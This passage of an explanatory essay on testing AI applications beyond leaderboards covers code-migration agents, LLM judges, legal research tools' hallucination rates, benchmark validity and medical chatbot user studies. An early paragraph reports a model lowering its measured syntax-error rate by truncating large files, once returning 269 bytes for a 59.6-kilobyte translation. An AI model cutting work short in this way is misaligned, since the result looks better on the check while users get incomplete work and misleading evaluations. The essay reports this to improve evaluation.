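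The shop could easily make this mistake in its own tests. If half of its test customers are not entitled to a refund, an assistant that never issues one scores 50% on an end-state check. The shop would see the fault if it scored valid and invalid requests separately. It could also require a correct explanation for each refusal.

An agent can raise its score by leaving part of the work undone. When EPAM stopped splitting Oracle files into pieces and had GPT-4.1 nano convert 1,802 of them whole, the rate of syntax errors fell from 14.87% to 11.65%. But the model had shortened about 69 of the larger files to less than 35% of their expected length, and shorter files contain fewer errors because they contain less code. For one file, whose correct translation was 59.6 kilobytes long, it returned 269 bytes and a remark that a full conversion would need thorough rewriting.

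Copying old answers can also score higher than doing the task. The follow-up tested whether an agent improves by remembering earlier translations, and scored its output by similarity to a reference answer. A simple program that copied the answer to the most similar training example scored 0.222, while no language model scored above 0.163. It did so well because 72% of the test items shared their reference answer with a training item. After the researchers properly separated the training and test sets, the program's score fell to 0.119, below the models' scores, and the agent's memory no longer had a detectable benefit.

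### Judges that change their minds

The judge that reversed 16.2% of its verdicts on identical input came from the migration project, where it had to tell deliberate from accidental behaviour. Judges vary greatly in how often they reverse their verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed between 0.13% and 0.24% of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Judges are less consistent on close calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges chose repeatedly between pairs of similar answers at a temperature of 1, and each judge's rate of changed verdicts exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. A team can measure its own judge's stability by running it twice on the same answers.

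An LLM judge can be stable and still judge poorly. In an earlier EPAM study, three LLM judges looked for faults in written software specifications, with balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.89. A rule based only on specification length reached 0.88. The judges were still useful because their findings included the right type of fault in 84% to 92% of the faulty specifications. Grynets and colleagues therefore let judges explain and prioritise failures but not decide whether a result passes. Where possible, they decide that by running the code or checking the recorded effects.

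### No comparison with public benchmark scores

The study does not compare its results with the models' scores on public benchmarks, so despite its title, it cannot show whether leaderboards would have picked the right models. It assumes that a team has already used leaderboards to draw up a shortlist, and it does not provide a general ranking.

The study has too few results to show whether public benchmark scores predict performance in these applications. The 108 correct migrations come from one combination of models. Only three chatbot models have repeated scores, and those scores are nearly equal. The support agent ran with six models, but only once per task and without a check that its actions were correct. A fair test would run many models several times in the same application and score them on correct outcomes. Grynets and colleagues plan to score the support tasks for correctness next.

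## Legal research tools sold as free of invented citations

EPAM published its prototypes' failures, but LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, published no test results when they began selling AI research tools in late 2023. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said the company's method reduced hallucinations (false or invented output) "to nearly zero". Lawyers had good reason to want such assurances, because a New York lawyer had recently faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

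Both companies based their claims on how their products work. Like the shop's assistant, each tool searches a database of documents and gives the results to a language model (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The companies inferred that the answers would be reliable because the documents in the database are real. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found no published evidence for that inference and tested it.

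### The 2024 test

The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not select questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and to GPT-4 without retrieval.

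The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Checking the source matters because a real citation can still mislead. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it gave the correct citation for a real case that another judge had decided. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) likewise argues that a cited source must exist and also support the statement for the relevant court and date.

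| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of these tools, so retrieval probably helped. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was only 17% because it gave so few complete answers. Among its complete answers, about 45% contained a hallucination, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI.

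A good database did not prevent these errors, because the search can return the wrong documents and the model can misread what it is given. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and faulty reasoning to 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. In several answers, Westlaw stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. The researchers suspect that the product hides citations to overruled cases, which would leave some of its least reliable statements without a source to check.

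Grading such answers takes legal judgment. A fourth evaluator independently graded 48 of them and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time. A later check of every answer marked as a hallucination gave nearly identical results.

### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests of AI-Assisted Research showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included types of question the product rarely or never receives. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not claim to estimate the everyday error rate. Both sets of results could therefore be right, but Thomson Reuters gave only a summary figure for its tests. Difficult questions are a fair test of a promise of almost no hallucinations, because lawyers need research tools most when the law is unclear.

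In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis said that it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection", and that it had since released a second version of the tool. This defence is narrow, because a link to a real case satisfies the promise even if the case is irrelevant to the answer.

There was also a dispute about which product the researchers had tested. The only Thomson Reuters product in the first version of the study was Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the "nearly zero" remark was about a different product, AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to that product three times. After the company relented, the researchers added AI-Assisted Research to the study and found that it hallucinated about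 twice as often as the other two tools.

### Later measurements

The products have changed since 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study came before LexisNexis's Protégé and the August 2025 release of Westlaw's CoCounsel. Later tests used different questions, so they do not show whether the rates have fallen since 2024.

For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 American legal research questions without knowing who had written them. Three specialist products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. The specialist products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources, so their databases seem to have improved the citations more than the answers. However, Legal IT Insider's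 *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reported that the market leaders were absent. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer.

The market leaders, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, did much worse on a harder task. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested them with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a particular unemployment insurance rule. Westlaw AI was right on 58% and Lexis+ AI on 64%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the rules that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules. Westlaw AI accepts at most 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question.

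The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, also had gaps. After the researchers corrected it for a tool from their own group, that tool's measured accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so those tools' scores may be somewhat too low.

### From a benchmark to a client

A law firm that buys a legal research tool cares most about what happens to its clients. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes how a buyer might reason. The model answers benchmark questions well, so an application built on it should draft good memos. Lawyers review the drafts, so the final memos should be even better, and clients should suffer little harm.

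The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how the later steps can go wrong. A court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky had a staff member use CoCounsel to draft an appeal brief, then worked on the draft for six hours. The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations did not appear in them, and it misdescribed two earlier decisions. The court removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment. His client needed a new lawyer and new briefs, which delayed the appeal. We can't tell from a single case how often this happens, but it shows that hours of work on a draft do not guarantee that anyone has checked its sources.

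Dahn (2024), the Thomson Reuters executive who answered the Stanford study, complained in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that the debate had ignored how much harm errors do. Dahn has a point, because neither the company's 90% nor the researchers' 33% measures harm to clients.

Reynolds builds on a view of validity from educational testing that the measurement theorist Michael Kane set out in 2013. On this view, validity belongs to a claim someone makes from the scores, not to the test itself. A high score on a legal benchmark may be good evidence that a model will answer similar questions correctly, but poor evidence that a firm's memos will be sound.

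Suppose there is good evidence for each of two claims. C₁ might be that models with high benchmark scores write better drafts, and C₂ that lawyers correct most errors in drafts. Reynolds's non-composition principle is

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

When a conclusion depends on two inferences in sequence, having sufficient evidence for each one does not guarantee that the evidence for the whole chain is sufficient for the intended use.

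### Checking whether two studies connect

Reynolds's audit begins by describing the start and end of each step in five fields. The table gives these descriptions for a benchmark and for a firm's study of its own memos.

| Field | Benchmark | Firm's study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A particular model | Model, database, prompts and lawyer's review together |
| Population | New questions written to the same rules | Two kinds of research request from the firm's records |
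| Conditions | Fixed prompt and scoring | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Correct answer | Serious error left in the final memo |
| Period | Date of the test | The next six months |

Both studies are about "legal tasks", but they differ in every field. Linking them would require further evidence that the benchmark result predicts the firm's result. The arguments over the 2024 test were also about these fields. Thomson Reuters disputed the population, LexisNexis disputed the outcome and the period, and LawNext disputed the object.

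Reynolds gives an example of two true findings that do not show an application's final memos are reliable. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant text comes with the question. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in the application's drafts. If the application's search misses a decisive case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, one memo in five has a serious defect. Both findings are still true, because the benchmark did not test search and the review study did not count omissions.

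Even when all five fields match, the combined prediction can be wrong. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the quality of its draft and Z the quality of the memo after review. The prediction the firm needs is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over every possible draft quality d. One study may supply P(D | B), which shows how drafts vary with the score. Another may supply P(Z | D), which shows how well review works on drafts of a given quality. But the formula needs P(Z | D, B), and the simpler P(Z | D) can generally replace it only if the benchmark score tells us nothing more about the final memo once we know the quality of the draft.

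Suppose lawyers review 100 drafts from each of two systems. When the stronger system fails, it usually leaves out a case, which is hard for the lawyers to notice, whereas they can easily catch the invented citations that make up most of the weaker system's failures.

| | Higher benchmark score | Lower benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a defect | 10 | 30 |
| Defects that lawyers catch | 2 | 28 |
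| Memos still defective | 8 | 2 |
| Prediction from the average catch rate | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The lawyers catch 30 of the 40 defects, or 75%. If the firm applies that average to both systems, it will predict that the stronger one leaves fewer defective memos, when it actually leaves four times as many. The firm could find the mistake by analysing each kind of defect separately, but only if the review study recorded them separately.

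### A law firm's own test

Reynolds illustrates the audit with an imaginary group of employment lawyers in Ontario who want an application to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The application uses a model with a high score on a legal benchmark. All the results in this example are hypothetical.

The firm takes 200 past requests of each kind. Before the application runs, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. A memo is defective if it omits one of these, contains a citation that matches no real source, or cites a passage that does not support the statement it is cited for. The application drafts each memo twice, once normally and once with similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results, which can mislead a model. Lawyers then review every draft.

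The firm decides in advance to accept a defect rate below 3% after review and to allow no citations that lead nowhere. It supports a use only if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the defect rate is below 3%. The claim fails if the corresponding lower limit is above 3% or if any citation that leads nowhere remains. Any other result leaves the claim unresolved.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | Limit of interval | Result |
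|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper, 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, with distractors | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper, 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower, 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, with distractors | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower, 8.41% | Defeated |

The firm can therefore use the application for termination clauses, provided that lawyers review every memo and nobody changes the model, database or review procedure. It cannot use the application for notice periods, because two citations that led to no source survived review even with normal search results. With distractors, the termination-clause result missed the firm's standard by one defect. The firm needs to test more cases to find out whether the application fails under those conditions.

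Even if 200 memos contain no bad citations, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% by the same method.

The test also does not show whether higher benchmark scores go with fewer defects. The firm tested only one application, so the score was the same for every request and could not explain why some memos failed. Testing the score as a predictor would require running several systems on the same requests. Reynolds calls the local test a replacement for the benchmark evidence. This is accurate, since the local test's conclusion would hold even if the benchmark study did not exist. The benchmark remains useful mainly for choosing which products to try.

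### Information that an average loses

A study that reports only an average may leave out details that a later step needs. Suppose the firm in the example receives nine termination requests for every notice request. With normal search results, its average defect rate after review would be 1.35%, well below 3%, but the rate for notice requests would still be 9%.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's tests with irrelevant text showed that a stable average can hide large changes on individual questions. Reynolds adds that even measuring the size of each change can miss a problem. Suppose ten of 100 questions carry an expected loss of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, both with and without the added text. No question's score changes, so the results look as stable as those of a model without such failures. A firm whose requests resemble those ten questions needs to know how often the model fails on them, which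 a report of stable scores would not show.

Reynolds therefore asks developers to keep results for each question, along with the prompts, settings and grading decisions. Where privacy or trade secrets prevent publication, developers could give an independent auditor controlled access to these records.

### Does this add anything to Kane?

Kane already requires people who use test scores to state every inference from the score to the decision and to support the assumptions behind each one. Such an argument, if complete, would reveal any gap between two studies, so Reynolds's principle may seem redundant.

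Reynolds accepts that Kane's theory has no gap here, but replies that evidence about AI usually comes from separate groups, and nobody plans their studies as one argument. Kane's remark that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link applies only if the studies fit together as one argument, and the audit gives people a routine way to check whether they do.

This defence is reasonable, but it makes the contribution a practical one, and Reynolds has not yet shown that the audit works in practice. The legal example is invented, and the simulations test statistical measures, not whether audits lead to better decisions. Reynolds suggests comparing evaluators who use the audit with others who don't. A company could also exploit loopholes in the method by narrowing a failed claim until it passes, or by filling in every field while relying on a poor answer key.

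### Cost and responsibility

Describing each study in five fields takes little work, and Reynolds thinks software could do much of it. Those descriptions alone would have exposed the weakness in the vendors' original claims about the quality of their tools' answers, which relied on the quality of a database rather than on a published test.

Collecting the missing evidence can be expensive. In the Ontario design, two lawyers each prepare authority lists for 400 requests. If each list takes half an hour, that is 400 hours of lawyers' time before anyone reviews the 800 drafts. Few small firms could afford this for one product. Reynolds suggests that a firm could instead check a modest number of closed files, run the application alongside normal work without using its memos, and log the errors. The results would justify only a narrow use, and rare failures would remain unknown. The shop could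 test its refunds more cheaply, because its payment records show exactly what each customer received.

No single organisation can carry out the whole audit. The developer knows which model the product uses, how it did on each benchmark question and when it changes. The firm knows what its lawyers ask, how carefully they review drafts and what happens to clients. Outside researchers can test products on the same questions, but they cannot see the developer's or the firm's records, and vendors may restrict their access. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, so Magesh and colleagues had to enter their questions by hand.

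Law firms could share some of the work. Several large firms supplied questions and reference answers for the Vals AI test, and Thomson Reuters has proposed a group to maintain common legal benchmarks. A shared set of requests and authority lists would save each firm much of the preparation, but each firm would still have to test its own review procedure.

The firm needs little help from the developer to test its own memos, except for notice of updates. Magesh and colleagues saw the tools' answers change even during their study. If a vendor will not freeze a version or explain its changes, Reynolds recommends permitting narrower use, and the firm would have to repeat part of its test regularly.

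## Medical chatbots in the hands of the public

Most people who ask a chatbot about chest pain lack the training to check its answers, unlike lawyers using a research tool. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The user chooses what to tell the chatbot and what to do with its reply, so the user is part of the system, and a test of the model alone leaves the user out.

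### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 to find out how much such a test misses. Three doctors had written ten scenarios about common illnesses. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, which could be self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

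The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers in total. Participants had to give the level of care and list every condition they considered relevant. The list counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

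The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each. The table shows these results and how often each model mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation, relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone, right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

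People who used these models did much worse than the models alone. No group using a chatbot named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of answers, and none chose the right level of care in more than 44.2%. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on each figure is about four percentage points.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct (odds of 0.5), then about 47% of the control group's were (odds of 0.88).

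The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Of all 2,400 answers, 43.0% (±2.0 points) were right, compared with 20% for guessing. A study of this size could easily miss a real difference of five points between two groups. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. Wrong guesses were not penalized, so a longer list of conditions was more likely to include a correct one. Chatbot users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked to name every relevant condition may well list more. The gap was smaller for the level of care, where each answer was a single choice and this scoring rule had no effect. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average, so even a user who gave the model every detail and followed its advice exactly would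 often have chosen the wrong one.

### Where the right answer was lost

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but they mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with users. Much of that drop came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

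One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In another scenario, where the patient had bleeding around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent replies to similar messages, but only the participant told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly. That is a medically important difference between the messages, and a doctor would have asked the other participant how the headache started.

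The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. Another reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. One conversation included part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain. Some users narrowed the possible answers by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" But one participant with the kidney stone scenario corrected Llama 3's misreading and reached the right conclusion.

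The larger loss came after the model replied. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in roughly a third of final answers, so users kept a correct suggestion at most about half the time. They had trouble telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

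A rough calculation suggests that users lost more by dropping correct suggestions than by describing their symptoms poorly. If they had described their symptoms well enough for the models to suggest a relevant condition as often as they did when tested alone, but had still kept only half of the correct suggestions, about 47% of their answers would have been right, roughly the same as in the control group. If they had described their symptoms no better but kept every correct suggestion, the figure would have been 69%.

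### Medical exam questions as a forecast

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a standard benchmark would have predicted these results. They used MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and picked out 236 that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's score on the matching questions with the results of the people who had used it.

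The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so the exam scores did not predict which scenarios users would do poorly on.

This is good evidence that a high exam score does not guarantee good results with users, but the lack of correlation is harder to interpret. Some scenarios had few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, so a single question moved the score by 17 points, and that much noise can hide a real relationship. The comparison also doesn't establish whether models with better exam scores help people more, because that would require many models and the study had three.

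### Simulated patients

Real participants are expensive, so developers often replace them with a language model that plays the user. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge. They gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models ten times.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the figures for real people. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

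If simulated patients and real people found the same scenarios difficult, people should score higher on the scenarios where simulated patients do. We can measure this with the slope of people's scores against simulated patients' scores. When simulated patients score ten points higher on a scenario, a slope of 1 means that people also score ten points higher, and a slope of 0 means that people's scores don't change. For level of care, the slopes for the three models ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the highest plausible slope for naming conditions was about 0.5.

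The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran the customer-service test τ-bench with 451 real people and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. CRM-Agent-Bench also relies on a simulated user. A simulated customer may supply an order number as soon as the assistant asks for it, while a real one may describe the product instead.

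A company cannot correct for this by subtracting a few points from every score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were also the poorest substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

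A simulator may still be useful for ranking agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether simulated users behave like real ones from whether they rank agents correctly. A simulator that raises every agent's success rate by the same amount would rank them correctly, but it could not be used to estimate how often a product fails. Bean and colleagues used one simulator with one prompt, and a better simulator might have behaved more like their participants.

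### Older models, written scenarios and little practice

All three models in the Oxford study are now old, and Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks. But the models working alone already named conditions correctly in about 95% of cases, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to naming them. A more knowledgeable model could add little unless it also got more information from users or made its best suggestion clearer. There was much more room for a better model to help users choose the right level of care.

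Newer products had not clearly solved that problem by early 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 960 replies to 60 written cases, the feature understated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. According to *CARE-Bench*, it also recommended too much care for 64.8% of the cases that people could have handled at home. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer models. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. Neither test involved real users, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

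The participants were also not ill. They read about symptoms and received £2.25 for taking part. Someone in real pain would probably try harder and could answer questions that the text did not cover, but a frightened person may describe symptoms less clearly than someone calmly reading a page. The control group worked from the same scenarios, so the artificial setup affects the comparison between groups less than it affects the absolute scores. It could still have lowered the chatbot users' scores more, because their results depended on how much they chose to type.

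Practice is a better explanation for the control group's advantage. Its members used sources they already knew, while the chatbot users used an assigned model for at most two scenarios. Regular users may learn to describe symptoms more fully. A control group today would also probably see AI-generated advice in search results without asking for it, whereas AI summaries were still uncommon there in 2024.

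### Studies in which people got more help

An earlier trial suggests that the kind of tool matters. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Germany choose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care for a case based on a real patient's description. The participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again. Ada raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while accuracy with ChatGPT went from 54.8% to 54.2%.

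Participants in this trial did not chat with either tool. The researchers had entered each case themselves, so users' omissions cannot explain why ChatGPT failed to help. Either its advice was no better than people's own judgment, or they did not use it well. The trial also shows that laypeople can benefit from software advice when the tool is good enough. Xi (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a similar finding by Cotte and colleagues, that an AI symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Like Ada, the platform was a dedicated tool, not a general chatbot.

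Google tested chatbots that interview users to stop them from leaving out symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five agents, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. One agent let the user lead, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these covered the standard questions of a medical history, including where the symptom was, when it began, how severe it was and how often it occurred. The Oxford participants left out these details about the gallstones and the headache.

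Clinicians compared the agents' lists with diagnoses that 517 participants had received from a healthcare provider. A list counted as accurate if one of its top five entries matched the diagnosis. The agents that interviewed users were on average 27.6% more accurate than the agent that let users lead the conversation. Accuracy was 77.5% for the agents that covered the standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. All five agents ran on the same, already older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement came from their instructions.

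This is encouraging evidence, from people with real symptoms, that an application can get better information from its users. But Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list, not what users concluded or did next. In the Oxford study, the model gave participants many correct answers that they then left out of their own conclusions. The Google study did not test whether an interview prevents this, and it had no comparison group without AI.

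A second Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), did ask users how they had fared. The researchers invited 5,960 American adults to prepare for a medical appointment with either a plain chatbot or one of two agents that guided them through set steps. Users of the guided agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. Medical safety was similarly high for the plain chatbot and the guided agents.

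Feeling prepared is a reasonable goal for an appointment, where a clinician will make the medical decisions. It is weaker evidence that a chatbot helps someone decide whether to seek care at all. In the Oxford study, people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they were worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

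## What to test before relying on an application

Bean and colleagues learned how badly people did with their chatbots only by having people use them. Similarly, the shop has to test its refund assistant to find out how often it pays the wrong amount. Leaderboards can help the shop pick three or four models to try, because a model that scores far below the others will probably also do worse in the assistant.

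Official guidance from 2026 supports this approach but covers whole systems unevenly. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, treats benchmarks as a possible starting point and advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, copy its real tools, and work where mistakes cannot affect live accounts. NIST published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations in January. Its second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own goals. The practices NAAIMES published in July do not cover tests of agents, simulated attacks or the interpretation of results.

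The table shows one possible plan for a shop that can accept a wrong payment on no more than 1% of requests.

| Possible failure | Test | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on ordinary requests | 300 different requests, once each | 300 |
| Right only some of the time | 40 requests, five times each | 200 |
| Sensitive to wording | 40 requests in 16 styles | 640 |
| Misled by documents | 40 requests with five kinds of bad document | 200 |
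| Mishandles a broken tool | 40 requests with three kinds of fault | 120 |
| Open to attack | Testers try to get money they are not owed | No fixed number |
| Misunderstood by customers | Trial with 60 customers | 60 |

### Turning requirements into test cases

Bhagat and colleagues borrowed their method from behaviour-driven development, a practice in software engineering. Each test specification describes a situation and the behaviour it calls for. One for the shop might read:

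- Scenario: one damaged item in a larger order
- Given: the customer bought two kettles at $40 each, and one arrived cracked
- When: the customer asks for money back on the cracked one
- Then: the assistant refunds $40 once and confirms that amount

Their program has GPT-4o write 300 specifications from a description of the system. An algorithm then picks 30 that differ and together draw on as many of the system's documents as possible. The program drops those it has no suitable documents for, which usually leaves 10 to 15. For each one, it finds relevant documents, links those that share names or data fields, and follows the links to form chains of five documents. GPT-4o writes ten conversations of seven questions each from these chains. Automatic checks and human reviewers then remove or correct faulty questions.

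These tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in an average score. With GPT-4o, a celebrity trivia chatbot failed 24.6% of the questions in QuAC, an existing human-written dataset, but 63.2% of those for the specification about celebrities' influence on politics. An airline assistant failed 78.6% of questions about flight times across time zones.

The new tests raised the failure rate by less than the claimed doubling when Bhagat and colleagues used the same documents for both kinds of test and had people grade the answers. Failures rose from 22.3% to 32.2% for celebrity trivia and from 32.2% to 44.0% for sports trivia. In two of the eight scenarios, the older questions were harder. The new questions are also designed to be difficult, and many require facts from several documents, so the failure rates do not estimate how often real users would meet a failure. The tests are more useful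 for finding kinds of failure. On 300 sports questions, they revealed 44 failures to find and combine documents, compared with 11 for the older dataset.

Someone at the shop should still read the generated cases. Ten people who reviewed 15 specifications for the airline assistant rated 84% realistic but only 65% relevant. Before human checking, reviewers judged only 81% to 84% of the generated answers correct, and a wrong answer key makes a good reply look like a failure. Microsoft has released an open-source tool, ASSERT, that also turns written requirements into tests, so the shop would not have to build its own.

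### Choosing how many wordings to try

Customers' past messages to the shop are the best guide to how they write, including how many typos they make. Rewording a test case takes little work because the correct refund stays the same. Removing the order number creates a new case, because the assistant should then ask for it.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide how many wordings are enough. An evaluator first runs a fairly cheap reference model on 100 wordings and calculates the average and variance of its scores. The evaluator then draws many random subsets of n wordings and measures how far each subset's average and variance are from the values for all 100. The evaluator chooses the smallest n for which at least 95% of subsets fall within a tolerance ε of those values. Lior and colleagues set ε at one percentage point for accuracy.

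For the average alone, ordinary statistics gives a rough answer:

n ≈ (1.96σ/ε)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across wordings. If σ is 4 points, a tolerance of one point requires about 62 wordings, and a tolerance of two points about 16. One point matters when two models are nearly equal on a leaderboard, but the shop can probably accept a tolerance of two.

Lior and colleagues found that the number of wordings needed differed between models and between datasets. A small Llama model gave a safe upper estimate for a much larger one, which would save money if it also held elsewhere. But the method can make 100 wordings look sufficient when they are not. Every subset is drawn from the same 100 wordings, so its average must approach the average of all 100 as the subset grows. The method also treats all wordings as equally likely. If the shop gets far more short messages than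 long ones, it should weight its results accordingly.

An average over wordings can look good even if customers who write in a particular way do badly. PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced, estimates the score for every wording without running every combination. In its simplest form it uses the same kind of formula that Bulut applied to leaderboards:

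log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β

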